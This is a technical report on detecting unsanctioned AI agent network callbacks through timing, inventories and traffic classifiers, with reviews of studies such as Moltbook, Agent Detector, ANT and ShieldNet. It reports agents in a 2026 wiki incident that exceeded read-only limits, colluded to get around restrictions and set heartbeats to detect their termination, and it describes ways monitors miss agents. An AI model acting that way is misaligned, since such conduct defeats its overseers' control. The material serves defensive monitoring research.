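The first problem was getting agents to see the posts. New posts stayed in the feed only about five to ten minutes before others pushed them out. An agent that checks the feed every 30 minutes, starting at a random moment, has a 17 to 33 per cent chance of looking while a given post is there. Moltbook also limited how often each account could post and suspended accounts that repeated themselves, so the researchers used several accounts and varied the text.

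The researchers first tested the wording of their posts in a laboratory. They saved a copy of the feed, replaced one post with their own, and pointed test agents running on several models at the copy. The agents largely ignored simple prompt injections and posts that looked like spam. They were more likely to respond to stories, open questions, and posts about agents' own configuration and heartbeats. The researchers settled on posts about a supposed "agent mesh" for coordinating agents.

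In less than a week, the page received about 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 IP addresses in over 70 countries. Some agents also published their own versions of the posts. The number of addresses only roughly indicates the number of agents, since several agents can share an address and one agent can use several. Zenity Labs puts the number of agents at over 1,000 in its summary and at "hundreds" in its conclusion.

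The test shows that a scheduled check-in can lead to an unscheduled callback. Haffey and colleagues required at least four connections before testing for a period. The 1,600 visits came from 1,000 addresses, so at most about 200 addresses could have visited four times or more, and at least 80 per cent had too few visits to test. A log from an agent's own network might have contained hundreds of regular contacts with Moltbook and one visit to Zenity's page.

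### Regularity of posts on Moltbook

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used posting times to estimate how much of the activity on Moltbook came from agents acting alone. An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li collected 226,938 posts from the site's first fourteen days and computed the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the intervals between posts for each of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts.

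| CoV of posting intervals | Accounts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li classed the 15.3 per cent of accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent above 1.0 as human-influenced. The median was 1.08, close to the value of 1 expected for posts made at random times.

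The classification cannot be tested directly, because nobody knows which posts a person prompted. It is also unreliable for accounts with few posts. Five posts give only four intervals, and if the posts come at random times, those intervals have a 20 per cent chance of a CoV below 0.5, or 13 per cent if the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by three instead of four. With eleven posts, the chance is below 3 per cent. Some of the accounts that Li classed as autonomous may therefore have posted at random times.

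Li also looked for supporting evidence in the content of the posts and the characteristics of the accounts' owners, but neither was significantly associated with regularity. The main check used an outage, when Moltbook went offline after researchers found its database exposed and reset every agent's login before reopening. Li reports that 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall, and concludes that human-operated agents returned first.

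This check is weaker than it looks, partly because the paper gives two opposite explanations of what happened. In one, agents on a heartbeat had to wait for their owners to log them in again. In the other, they needed no reconfiguration and resumed before the humans did, which Li uses to explain why 47.9 per cent of accounts counted as autonomous from 3 to 6 February. The figure of 36.9 per cent also doesn't match the 54.8 per cent given elsewhere. Li says the outage lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the methods section are about 68 hours apart.

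The outage can also make a regular account look irregular. Suppose an account posted exactly every four hours for fourteen days, except while the site was down. With a 68-hour gap, it would have 67 intervals of four hours and one of 68, giving a CoV of 1.56. A 44-hour gap would give 1.02. Li would class the account as human-influenced at either value, unless the calculation excluded the gap. In the method description, Li mentions removing intervals of less than a second, but not the gap from the outage.

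This could affect the check, because any account that posted before the outage and again soon after the restart has the gap among its intervals. Such an account is likely to count as irregular whoever was operating it, while an account that joined after the restart has no such gap. The high share of irregular accounts in the first six hours may partly reflect how many of the accounts posting then were from before the outage.

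### Irregular timing from automated accounts

Zerhoudi and colleagues used the same statistic and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They took the 100 most active accounts that were still running near the end of their 40-day collection and computed the CoV of the intervals between all their actions, comments as well as posts. Ninety-nine had a CoV of at least 0.7, which they called irregular. But they took this as a sign of automation, because the accounts acted in rapid bursts separated by idle periods. Of 545,833 intervals, 26 per cent were shorter than a second. The busiest account performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds, far faster than anyone can type.

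They also pooled the intervals from all 100 accounts and showed that the pooled intervals did not follow the exponential distribution expected of random arrivals. This is weak evidence that any single account's timing was not random, because pooling accounts that post at different rates would produce a similar mismatch even if each one posted at random. The very short intervals are better evidence of non-random timing.

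Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that, among posts that received comments, half got the first one within 55 seconds. They attribute this to automated accounts that are always on, but it is also compatible with ordinary heartbeats. If 1,000 agents each wake every 30 minutes at staggered times, one of them wakes every 1.8 seconds on average, so a new post can get a comment within a minute even though no agent is watching continuously.

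*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) takes a position that fits both studies better: "Regularity can be dispositive; irregularity, only evidential." A person is unlikely to post exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week. But an agent can act off schedule because another user mentions it, a program triggers it, a failed request needs repeating, or its owner closes the laptop or runs out of credit with the model provider. An agent can also check Moltbook on time and post nothing.

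Lewis examined agents that posted at uneven intervals but were almost certainly automated. One, called void_watcher, made nearly all its contributions in a single session of about eight hours, in clusters separated by long silences. In one cluster it sent three different replies within 1.1 seconds, answering comments that other agents had posted about three minutes earlier. A person could not have typed them that fast. The timing is evidence that software wrote and sent the replies, but it does not show whether a person had told the agent to reply.

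Regular timing has a similar limit, because it shows that something is automated but not that it is an AI agent. A simple script can post on a timer, and Zenity Labs points out that an owner can make an OpenClaw agent publish exact wording at set times. Li found one account that posted 6,705 comments, most often three seconds apart, and suspected a script running under a rate limit. Moltbook's own limits could also make timing regular. Established accounts could post only once every 30 minutes, so an account that always posted as soon as it could would look as if it had a half-hour heartbeat. Some accounts were also people, such as the researcher at Tenable, who wrote a small command-line tool and used it to post as a bot.

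### Posts are not connections

All these studies of Moltbook accounts timed what agents published, whereas a defender sees connections. If an agent checks the feed and decides not to post, the visit appears in its network's log but not on the site. Such visits were likely because, according to Zenity Labs, Moltbook's heartbeat file contained instructions for agents to check their messages at every heartbeat but to post only when they had something to share.

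The effect on the CoV is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent wakes exactly once every period P and posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before. The number of wake-ups from one post to the next, N, equals n with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ p

N has a mean of 1/p and a variance of (1 − p)/p². The interval between posts is N × P, so

CoV = [P√(1 − p)/p] ÷ [P/p] = √(1 − p)

If the agent posts at a quarter of its wake-ups, p is 0.25 and the CoV is √0.75, or 0.87. Li's method would put this agent in the ambiguous middle group, even though its timer is perfectly regular. To lower its CoV to 0.5, the agent would have to post at three-quarters of its wake-ups. The formula is the same as the one given earlier for a beacon with missing log records, because a skipped post changes the intervals in the same way as a lost record.

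Autocorrelation can still find the timer. Suppose the agent wakes every 30 minutes and posts on one wake-up in four, and an analyst counts its posts in five-minute bins. One bin in six contains a wake-up and one in 24 contains a post, so the variance of the count is 1/24 × 23/24 = 0.0399. Two bins 30 minutes apart both contain a post with probability 1/6 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/96. Subtracting the square of the mean, (1/24)², gives a covariance of 0.0087. The autocorrelation at 30 minutes is 0.0087/0.0399, or about 0.22. It is the same at 60 and 90 minutes and about −0.04 at the lags between.

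For a week of data, the 95 per cent noise band is ±0.044, so the peak at 30 minutes is about five times the limit. The posts are two hours apart on average, but the autocorrelation peaks at 30 minutes because every pair of posts is separated by a whole number of half-hours. A day of data would contain only about 12 posts, and the peak would be less than twice the limit.

If an agent contacts Moltbook at every wake-up, the CoV of the intervals between its connections is close to zero, whatever it posts. The posting studies therefore probably understate the regularity of agents' connections in a flow log, at least for agents that do little besides check in.

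### Other reasons a timer can look irregular

Skipped posts can't explain all the irregular accounts, because √(1 − p) is never greater than 1 and more than half of Li's accounts were above that. Human prompting is one possible explanation, but ordinary features of an agent on a perfect timer can also push the CoV well above 1:

| Behaviour of an agent with an exact 30-minute timer | CoV of its connections |
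| --- | --- |
| One connection at every heartbeat | 0 |
| One connection at a random quarter of heartbeats | 0.87 |
| Three connections in quick succession at every heartbeat | 1.4 |
| Five connections in quick succession at every heartbeat | 2.0 |
| One connection at every heartbeat from 09:00 to 21:30, none overnight | 2.3 |

If an agent's tools open a burst of m connections at every heartbeat, m − 1 of every m intervals between connections are near zero and the other is nearly as long as the heartbeat period. The coefficient of variation (CoV) of the intervals is then about √(m − 1).

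Some of the accounts that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied may have run on a heartbeat. The accounts averaged almost 5,500 actions each in up to 40 days, and a 30-minute heartbeat fires 1,920 times in 40 days. About three actions in quick succession at each heartbeat would account for the total and give a CoV of 1.4, which the researchers would class as irregular. Some accounts clearly didn't work this way, such as the one that acted every few milliseconds, but a high CoV alone can't rule out a heartbeat for the others.

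An analyst can handle bursts by recording only whether each time bin contains any connection, as Hu and colleagues do when they merge bins. With five-minute bins, a burst of five connections counts as one contact unless it runs into the next bin.

OpenClaw's documentation gives an example in which heartbeats run only between 09:00 and 22:00. A 30-minute heartbeat would then produce 25 half-hour intervals and one of 11.5 hours each day. The long interval raises the coefficient of variation to 2.3. The histogram method of Oprea and colleagues would still label the series automated, because 96 per cent of the intervals fall in one bin and the method requires about 92 per cent.

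Language models take a variable time to answer, so the timing of an agent's later connections in a turn is less predictable than that of its first. The effect is small for a 30-minute heartbeat. If heartbeats start at fixed clock times and the delay before a connection has a standard deviation of 15 seconds, the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the intervals between contacts is √2 × 15/1,800, or about 0.01. If the agent contacts a site only after 16 model calls, each with an independent delay of that kind, the standard deviation of the total delay rises to 60 seconds and the CoV to about 0.05. Such delays could scatter the contacts across one-second bins, but most would not move a contact into a different five-minute bin.

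Agents also act in response to events. A finished background task can wake an OpenClaw agent early, and the owner can trigger a heartbeat by hand, which wakes every agent in the installation that has a heartbeat. OpenClaw limits these extra turns to one every 30 seconds, and a further guard holds back new starts after five in a minute. Work that exceeds the limits waits until they expire, so a busy period could produce contacts about 30 seconds apart that are unrelated to the heartbeat.

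Random events weaken the timer's signal but don't remove it. Suppose a timer wakes the agent every 30 minutes, random events wake it equally often on average, and each wake-up causes one connection. In five-minute bins, the timer contributes a variance of 5/36 and the random events contribute 6/36. Only the timer's connections repeat on a schedule, so the autocorrelation at 30 minutes is 5/11, or about 0.45. The signal would be much weaker for an agent that answers messages all day and makes hundreds of event-driven connections for each scheduled one. Grouping connections by destination helps if the scheduled and event-driven ones go to different places, but both may go to the same model provider.

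### Request timing during a task

While an agent works on a task, the intervals between its requests depend mainly on how it reads pages and chooses actions. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, measured this for six web-browsing agents. They built a website, gave every agent the same instructions to visit seven pages and do one thing on each, and ran each agent 30 times.

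| Agent | Pace of requests |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Short bursts separated by long pauses |
| Claude | Fast and consistent, including between runs |
| Gemini | Slow, at fairly even intervals |
| Browser Use | Fast within a run, but speed varied between runs |

ChatGPT had the most variable intervals. Seven of its 30 runs took around 700 seconds, much longer than the rest. The researchers suspect the agent was waiting for confirmation or reasoning for longer. A fifth agent, AutoGen, took the longest between actions on a page, probably because it calls the language model before each action.

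These differences let a classifier identify the client from timing alone in about 86 per cent of complete runs, but it did poorly when it had only the first few requests to work from. Kang and colleagues warn that timing may change with the task, the website and the wording of the instructions.

Gemini sent requests at fairly regular intervals during a task because it repeated the same cycle of looking at the page, choosing an action and carrying it out. It was not following a schedule, since the requests stopped when the task ended and nothing in the experiment would have brought the agent back half an hour later. In a short window, though, a beaconing test could flag a steady series of requests to one site. An analyst would need to watch for longer to see whether the requests stopped or resumed.

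Kang and colleagues recorded individual requests at the website, which a flow log does not contain. With HTTP/2, a widely used version of the web's protocol, a client can send many requests over a single connection. If an agent sends 40 requests this way, a flow log may contain only one record, with one start time and a total number of bytes. That record would not show the bursts and pauses that distinguish ChatGPT from Gemini.

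The same can happen to a heartbeat. If an agent's software keeps its connection to a server open between heartbeats, the next heartbeat uses that connection and the log gets no new start time. A connection that stays open for five hours could carry ten half-hourly heartbeats and give the analyst no inter-arrival times. This depends on how long the two ends, and any firewall between them, let an idle connection stay open. If the connection closes after a few minutes of silence, each heartbeat opens a new one and the schedule is visible again. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can log each request separately, so it would record the heartbeats in either case.

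## Can timing separate an unsanctioned callback from an approved one?

An approved agent and an unapproved one can run the same software on the same timer and contact the same model provider. Their connections then have the same inter-arrival times, and no statistic computed from those times can tell them apart. The practical questions are how close real agents come to this case and which other records would separate them.

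### Behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, put the problem in a general form. They divide what a detector can observe about a running program p into two parts:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β is a program's behaviour, including the processes it starts and the number, duration, timing and volume of its connections. ι is its identity, which covers anything that names software or a service, such as a publisher, a host name or a range of network addresses. Programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b).

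Suppose an AI agent and an ordinary program whose remote service has nothing to do with AI make connections with the same timing. A detector that uses only timing can't tell them apart, so it either flags both and raises a false alarm about the ordinary program, or flags neither and misses the agent.

It is easy to construct an agent and a plain automation script that have the same processes and the same timing. For example, an agent might poll a model provider and pass commands to a shell, the program that runs typed commands. The matching script does the same with an online catalogue of software packages in place of the provider.

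Canale and Soulis call their statement trivial, and logically it is. Its importance depends on how many real programs behave almost exactly like agents. They argue that many do, because software installers and build tools also download files over encrypted connections and run commands. But they concede that real agents and automation may differ in ways that finer measurement could detect. A language model sends its answer in small pieces as it writes, which gives the traffic a recognisable pattern, and an agent's next command tends to follow the end of an answer. Both features count as behaviour under the paper's definition. Canale and Soulis leave a detector built on timing and volume to future work.

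Telling whether an agent is approved from its timing is harder than spotting an agent, because approval is the organisation's decision rather than a property of the program. If a company adds an agent to its approved list at noon, the agent's 11:30 contact was unsanctioned and its 12:30 contact is sanctioned, but the traffic is the same, so better measurement can't separate them. Timing can help only if unapproved agents happen to behave differently from approved ones.

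### Twelve agents and nine harmless programs

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, a free Windows program that looks for known AI tools and services. Once an hour, it compares a computer's running programs, connections, settings and installed software with a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for AI services. One rule reports a probable agent when a program is connected to a known model service and has also started a shell.

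They compared it with three simpler detectors on one laptop. The 12 test agents were short scripts, most of which contacted real AI services every five seconds with an invalid key, so no model ever produced a response. Three of the nine harmless programs used the same scripts but contacted two package catalogues and a Microsoft service instead. Five others were ordinary programming jobs, such as installing a package. The ninth was a loop of version-control commands that had inherited a setting meant for AI software.

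Two of the simpler detectors were structural rules. The narrower one flagged any script interpreter that had a connection to port 443 and a shell running beneath it, and the broader one dropped the requirement that the program be an interpreter. The third looked only for the names of known products. Canale and Soulis ran everything five times and counted the majority outcome:

| Detector | Agents flagged (of 12) | Twins flagged (of 3) | Other harmless programs flagged (of 6) |
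| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrower structural rule | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Broader structural rule | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The result for the twins was guaranteed because the researchers made them identical in everything the structural rules measure. The only other false alarm, a package installation, is more informative because nobody designed it to fool a detector. On the same laptop, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop.

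Agent Detector's perfect score probably overstates its performance. Two of its 12 detections occurred in only three of five runs, and every scan took place within seconds of an agent starting, when the evidence was freshest. The researchers had also corrected the detector's mistakes after earlier runs of the same tests. Because there were so few programs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its precision is wide, from 74 to 100 per cent, and overlaps the intervals for the structural rules.

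The tests also provide limited evidence about timing, because neither structural rule used it. A timing rule would have failed on the twins too, because they kept the same five-second schedule, but nobody measured how often real automation keeps the same schedule as a real agent.

Detection that relies on identity can also miss agents. In a separate test, an agent reached its model through a relay, a server that passes requests to a provider under a different name. Agent Detector missed the agent in every run because the relay was not in the catalogue, but both structural rules flagged it.

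### Scans that fall between contacts

Agent Detector takes snapshots, so what it finds depends on when it scans. One test agent called its provider every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. Canale and Soulis scanned it 40 times at random intervals over about seven minutes. The agent had a connection open during 18 of the scans, and Agent Detector reported it in 15 of the 40 (38 per cent). If each scan independently had a 38 per cent chance of detecting the agent, five scans in a row would all miss it about one time in ten.

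Scans on a fixed schedule aren't independent, though. In the main tests, Agent Detector caught this agent in three of five runs with ordinary user rights and in none of five with administrator rights. The researchers found that the difference came from timing, not user rights. Agent Detector succeeded when its third scan began less than about 26 seconds after the start and failed when the scan began up to a second later, because the agent closed its connection at about that time.

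The same could happen with a heartbeat. Suppose a home-made agent wakes on the hour and half-hour, works for two minutes and leaves no files that a scan would recognise. An hourly scan at ten past would always find it idle. Jitter in the scan times would help the defender, because a scan at a random moment has a 2 in 30 chance of catching the agent at work. Over a day, 24 random scans would catch it at least once with probability 1 − (28/30)²⁴, or about 81 per cent.

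Agent Detector can also identify the service at the other end of a connection only for a limited time. Many AI services share network addresses with unrelated sites, so Agent Detector works out which service a program is using from the names the computer has recently looked up. Windows keeps the results of those lookups for only a few minutes. When the researchers held 12 agents' connections open for six minutes, Agent Detector could not name the service behind any of them after 295 seconds. Anthropic publishes a range of addresses reserved for its own service, so connections to that range don't have this problem. A network's DNS log would also help because it keeps old results, but it doesn't include lookups that a program encrypts.

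### AgentPrint

If an agent's traffic has a distinctive pattern, an analyst might recognise the agent without knowing the name of the service. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a system called AgentPrint. It divides the encrypted traffic between a user and an agent into short intervals, counts the packets and bytes in each one, and passes the counts to a neural network trained on examples.

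The patterns come from how agents work. A web search produces one burst of traffic for the retrieval and another for the summary. Image generation produces some text, then a wait, then a large transfer. AgentPrint distinguished five kinds of activity with 94 per cent accuracy. It also identified which of 50 agents a person was using, with an average F1 score of 0.866. In tests that added agents missing from its training data, the median score was somewhat lower but still above 0.80.

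These scores may be higher than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers wrote prompts to trigger each agent's main function. They found that other requests could produce generic traffic. AgentPrint also needs a recording of individual packets, so a flow log is not enough.

More importantly for callbacks, AgentPrint analyses the traffic between a user and an agent, not the connections the agent then makes to other sites. It could help a company notice an employee using an unapproved agent, if that agent was among its training examples, but it could not show that an approved agent had started contacting somewhere new.

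The researchers present AgentPrint as a privacy threat, and a company that used it would expose its employees to that threat. In a test with 49 volunteers, the method used each person's preferred agents to guess which of 12 occupational groups they belonged to. The right group was among its top three guesses 69 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

### The ANT benchmark

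In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the twin argument. They recorded 3,114 runs by AI agents on 20 tasks. Seventeen tasks were legitimate, and the other three were attacking a deliberately vulnerable website, writing malicious code, and trying to escape a restricted environment. They tested whether 13 existing methods of traffic analysis could tell the malicious runs from the harmless ones. They hid the source and destination addresses, so the methods had to work mainly from packet sizes, directions and timing, which makes them nearly detectors that use only β.

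All 13 methods were more than 90 per cent accurate, but labelling every run harmless would have been 90.4 per cent accurate, because the test set contained 189 harmless runs and only 20 malicious ones.

| Method | Accuracy | Malicious runs caught (of 20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calling every run harmless | 90.4% | 0 |
| AWF | 90.4% | 3 |
| FlowLens | 92.3% | 4 |
| TrafficFormer | 93.3% | 6 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 97.6% | 17 |

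Seven of the 13 methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. Most of the failures were on particular tasks. Four methods caught nearly all the website attacks, which involve scanning and other visible network activity, but none of the runs that wrote malicious code or tried to escape. An agent writing malware calls its model and edits files much as it would when writing ordinary software. These runs closely resembled legitimate ones even though nobody had designed them to.

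They were not identical, however, because four other methods did relatively well on all three malicious tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated attempts and changes of strategy leave traces in the traffic. This somewhat supports Canale and Soulis's concession that richer behavioural features might work where simple rules fail.

It is less clear how much timing contributed to the success. The most accurate method, Tik-Tok, was designed to use both the direction and the time of each packet, while Deep Fingerprinting was designed to use direction alone. Tik-Tok classified 205 of the 209 runs correctly and Deep Fingerprinting 204, a difference far too small to credit to timing.

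A real network would be harder than this test. The researchers split the runs at random within each task, so the methods were tested only on tasks they had seen in training. Part of the data came from controlled environments, and the researchers warn that its timing may differ from real use. Malicious runs would also be much rarer than the one in ten in the test. Deep Fingerprinting wrongly flagged two of the 189 harmless runs, or about 1 per cent. If one run in 1,000 were malicious, only about 7 per cent of its alerts would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

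The labels in ANT also differ from the ones a defender needs here. An unapproved agent answering an ordinary question would count as harmless in ANT, and an approved agent writing malware for its user would count as malicious even if it contacted only an approved provider. A perfect score on ANT would therefore not show that a method could detect unsanctioned callbacks.

### Approved agents with compromised tools

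An approved agent can also make an unsanctioned callback through one of its tools. Many agents get their tools from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. An attacker who controls a tool's code can make the tool contact another site whenever the agent uses it and still return the right answer. The tool's description and output don't change, so the model receives no sign of the callback.

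In *ShieldNet*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) added 29 kinds of attack to tools from 139 real MCP servers and recorded the network traffic each time an agent used one. Programs that scan tool descriptions caught almost none of the altered tools. Their own system, also called ShieldNet, decrypts the traffic and lists the events of each tool call in order, such as name lookups, connections and web requests. A small language model trained on such lists then classifies the call as malicious or not.

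ShieldNet had an F1 score of 0.995 on individual tool calls, but a high score was easy to get because about 95 per cent of the benchmark's examples were malicious. In a similar comparison that scored whole tools, a detector that flagged every tool still scored 0.974. ShieldNet's false-alarm rate is better evidence. It wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of harmless calls, so an agent that made 1,000 harmless calls a day would cause about eight false alarms. General-purpose models given the traffic, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, wrongly flagged between 27 and 34 per cent of harmless tools, compared with 2 per cent for ShieldNet.

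This is good evidence for monitoring agents' network traffic, but not for relying on timing alone, because the event lists include site names and the contents of decrypted requests as well as times. Yuan and colleagues also recorded one tool call at a time and filtered out unrelated traffic, which removed most of the background that makes beacons hard to find on an office network.

The researchers' altered tools misbehaved every time the agent used them. The researchers leave delayed and slow attacks to future work, and they exclude tools that run on someone else's server. They therefore did not test a tool that waits a day and then calls its operator every hour. Such a tool would be the compromised tool most like traditional malware, and the periodicity tests from earlier sections might find it, especially if it kept calling while the agent was idle.

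### The wiki incident of 2026

In May and June 2026, AI agents used DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki, as a message board. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their task was to look up facts on the web under time pressure. According to the researchers, the agents were supposed to be able to read the web but not write to it. They used the wiki to share answers and discuss ways around their restrictions.

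| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11 May | Agents first try to edit a public wiki |
| 24 May | Agents first succeed in posting on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A human moderator notices the posts and begins removing them |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits in the following week |
| 21 June | Addresses linked to OpenAI visit the wiki for the first time |
| 22 June | The agents abruptly stop |
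| 1–2 July | Agents make a last, brief set of edits |
| Late August | Outside researchers find the posts |
| 4 September | The researchers publish their findings |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the incident |

Most of these dates come from collusion.wiki. The date of the moderator's clean-up, 2 June, comes from the timeline in Willison's *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026). The attribution to OpenAI was at first based on internet addresses and the names the agents gave themselves, but Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company confirmed it. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI called the episode an instance of misalignment similar to others it had already disclosed.

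The moderator was the first person known to have noticed. The researchers who made the incident public were searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agents, and had no access to OpenAI's systems. The public evidence doesn't show whether automated monitoring caught the activity, though Stan (2026) concludes in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that none did. Someone using addresses linked to OpenAI visited the wiki the day before the agents stopped, so the company may well have known by then, possibly because of an internal alarm. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had learned of the activity.

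A timing test that examined one agent at a time probably would not have helped. TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* (2026) reports 14,666 edits under 3,103 agent names, an average of fewer than five edits per name. That is too few for most periodicity tests, although agents also visited pages without editing them, which would add connections.

The task also had a timetable. In one example from collusion.wiki, an agent had nearly 16 minutes for its first question, then a break of more than 43 minutes, then windows as short as 65 seconds for later questions. Its connections would probably have clustered around those times whether it was looking up a statistic or posting an answer for others, so any rhythm in the traffic would have come from the approved task.

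Detecting the activity at the wiki required no special method, because the site had received 20 edits in the previous ten years and agents made one about every 47 seconds in the busiest week. On OpenAI's side, a rare-destination filter might have flagged such an obscure site at first, but agents doing web research visit obscure sites all the time. Reading a page and posting one both appear in a flow log as a connection to the same address, so even a perfect record of destinations would not have separated permitted reading from forbidden posting.

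collusion.wiki also reports that the agents set up heartbeats to discover when they would be terminated. These have a different purpose from the timers in the previous section, which wake an agent to do work. In a heartbeat of this kind, a program normally leaves a sign of life at intervals, and the last one shows roughly when it stopped. A periodicity test might find such signals, but it would flag approved agents with heartbeats too.

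A separate OpenAI incident that summer shows that a correct alarm may not be enough. According to the timeline on collusion.wiki, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to evaluations, tests of the company's own models, and decided the run did not need to be stopped. From 9 to 13 July, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Staff had correctly traced the traffic to an approved activity, but this did not establish whether everything the agents were doing was approved.

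### Lists of approved agents, destinations and schedules

Traffic does not show which callbacks the organisation has approved, so a detector has to get that information elsewhere, usually from an inventory. The simplest inventory lists approved agents and the destinations each may contact. Agent Detector has such a list for tools and services, and warns only about unapproved ones.

With a list of approved destinations, an analyst can identify an unsanctioned callback from a single connection. If an agent is allowed to contact only a model provider and two internal servers, for example, one connection to a file-sharing site is a violation. Checking the list can therefore catch one-off callbacks, which periodicity tests can't detect.

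Adding schedules to the list makes timing more useful. Many agents' intervals are in their settings, such as the 30-minute default in OpenClaw, so an administrator can record them in advance. Suppose an approved agent contacts its provider on the hour and half-hour, and an unapproved agent on the same machine contacts the same provider at 11 and 41 minutes past. Every destination in the log is approved, so the analyst needs the first agent's schedule to detect the second from its regular timing. The log has 96 contacts a day instead of the expected 48, and half of them come at the wrong times. With one-minute bins, the autocorrelation has the expected peak at 30 minutes and two unexpected ones of about 0.46, at 11 and 19 minutes.

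This works best for agents that do little except check in. If the approved agent also responds to messages, 48 extra contacts could easily go unnoticed among its unscheduled ones. An agent can also break its schedule for innocent reasons. A contact at an unexpected time is therefore weaker evidence than a contact with an unexpected destination, and should usually be a lower priority to investigate.

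Inventories go out of date quickly. Canale and Soulis found that an early version of their own catalogue lacked an address range that Anthropic had documented. They also cite a security vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developers' environments, in which about half had installed at least one MCP server, sometimes outside the central inventory. An incomplete inventory produces false alarms about agents that someone has approved, and staff may respond by approving whole categories of software to reduce alerts.

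Agent Detector treats a finding as approved if either the tool or the service is on the list. A company that approves a provider's service for one product could therefore also approve an employee's script that uses the same service. The company could instead approve specific combinations of agent, machine and destination, but that list would take more work to maintain. It would also require software on each computer, since flow logs don't identify programs.

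### Popular services and agents in the cloud

A list of destinations is least useful for services that everyone is allowed to use. An employee's unapproved agent may store files with the same cloud provider as the company, or use a personal account with the same model provider. Its traffic then has the same host name, encryption and perhaps schedule as approved traffic. A proxy that decrypts the traffic may reveal which account is in use, but a flow log can't. The crash report in the first section could just as easily have gone to a code-sharing site that the company's programmers use all day.

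The volume of data sent sometimes helps separate unsanctioned callbacks from approved ones. An agent that normally sends a few kilobytes to a service and suddenly sends several gigabytes is worth investigating, even if the service is approved. But small leaks do not stand out, and a large upload may be a backup.

Agents that run in a provider's cloud are even harder to monitor. Canale and Soulis give the example of GitHub's coding agent, which edits files and runs tests on remote computers. The employee's machine connects to GitHub to start the job and read the result, but the agent's connections to other sites come from the cloud. Those connections never pass through the company's network, so its logs don't record their timing or destinations. An inventory can record that the company allows the agent, but checking what the agent contacts requires logs from the provider or a setting that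 restricts its access.

A site's operators may have their own records of such a contact, but they are unlikely to know which company's agent made it or what that company has approved. In the wiki incident, the agents appear to have been running inside OpenAI, and the outside researchers had to reconstruct what happened from the wiki's public edit history.

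## What can be detected when the timing is random

Random variation in timing weakens the signal that periodicity tests measure. How quickly the signal weakens depends on whether the timing errors add up from one contact to the next.

### How variation blurs the autocorrelation peaks

Suppose a program contacts its server at intervals that vary independently around P with standard deviation s. The variations add up, so the k-th autocorrelation peak is centred on kP and has a width of about s√k. The peaks stay P apart while they widen, so later peaks get lower and eventually merge.

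When contacts are scheduled by the clock, the time between any two of them includes only two timing errors, one from each contact, however far apart they are. If the gaps between consecutive contacts have standard deviation s, longer gaps have the same standard deviation, so the peaks do not widen as the gaps get longer.

Take a program that makes contact about every 300 seconds for a day, with s = 15 seconds and normally distributed errors. An analyst who uses 30-second bins can expect roughly these autocorrelations, averaged over the ways the contacts could line up with the bins:

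| Peak (k) | Lag | Width, fixed delay (s) | Autocorrelation, fixed delay | Autocorrelation, tied to the clock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 min | 15 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 20 min | 30 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 45 min | 45 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 2 h 5 min | 75 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 8 h 20 min | 150 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

The clock-tied values fall at longer lags only because a one-day record has fewer pairs of bins that far apart. The 95 per cent noise band is about ±0.04, so the first peak is easy to find on either schedule. The fixed-delay peaks fall within this band after about three hours, and by the hundredth, neighbouring peaks have merged.

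A longer record also helps less when timing errors add up. The main peak in the fixed-delay program's periodogram levels off at about 40 times the power of randomly timed contacts, while the clock-tied program's peak keeps growing and reaches about 270 times that power after one day.

The timing of some real malware varies far less than this. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, the 302-second intervals of an IcedID infection varied by less than a second. Even if each interval had an independent error with a standard deviation of a full second, the errors would add up to only about eight seconds over the 69 recorded sessions, and the peaks would stay separate for more than two months.

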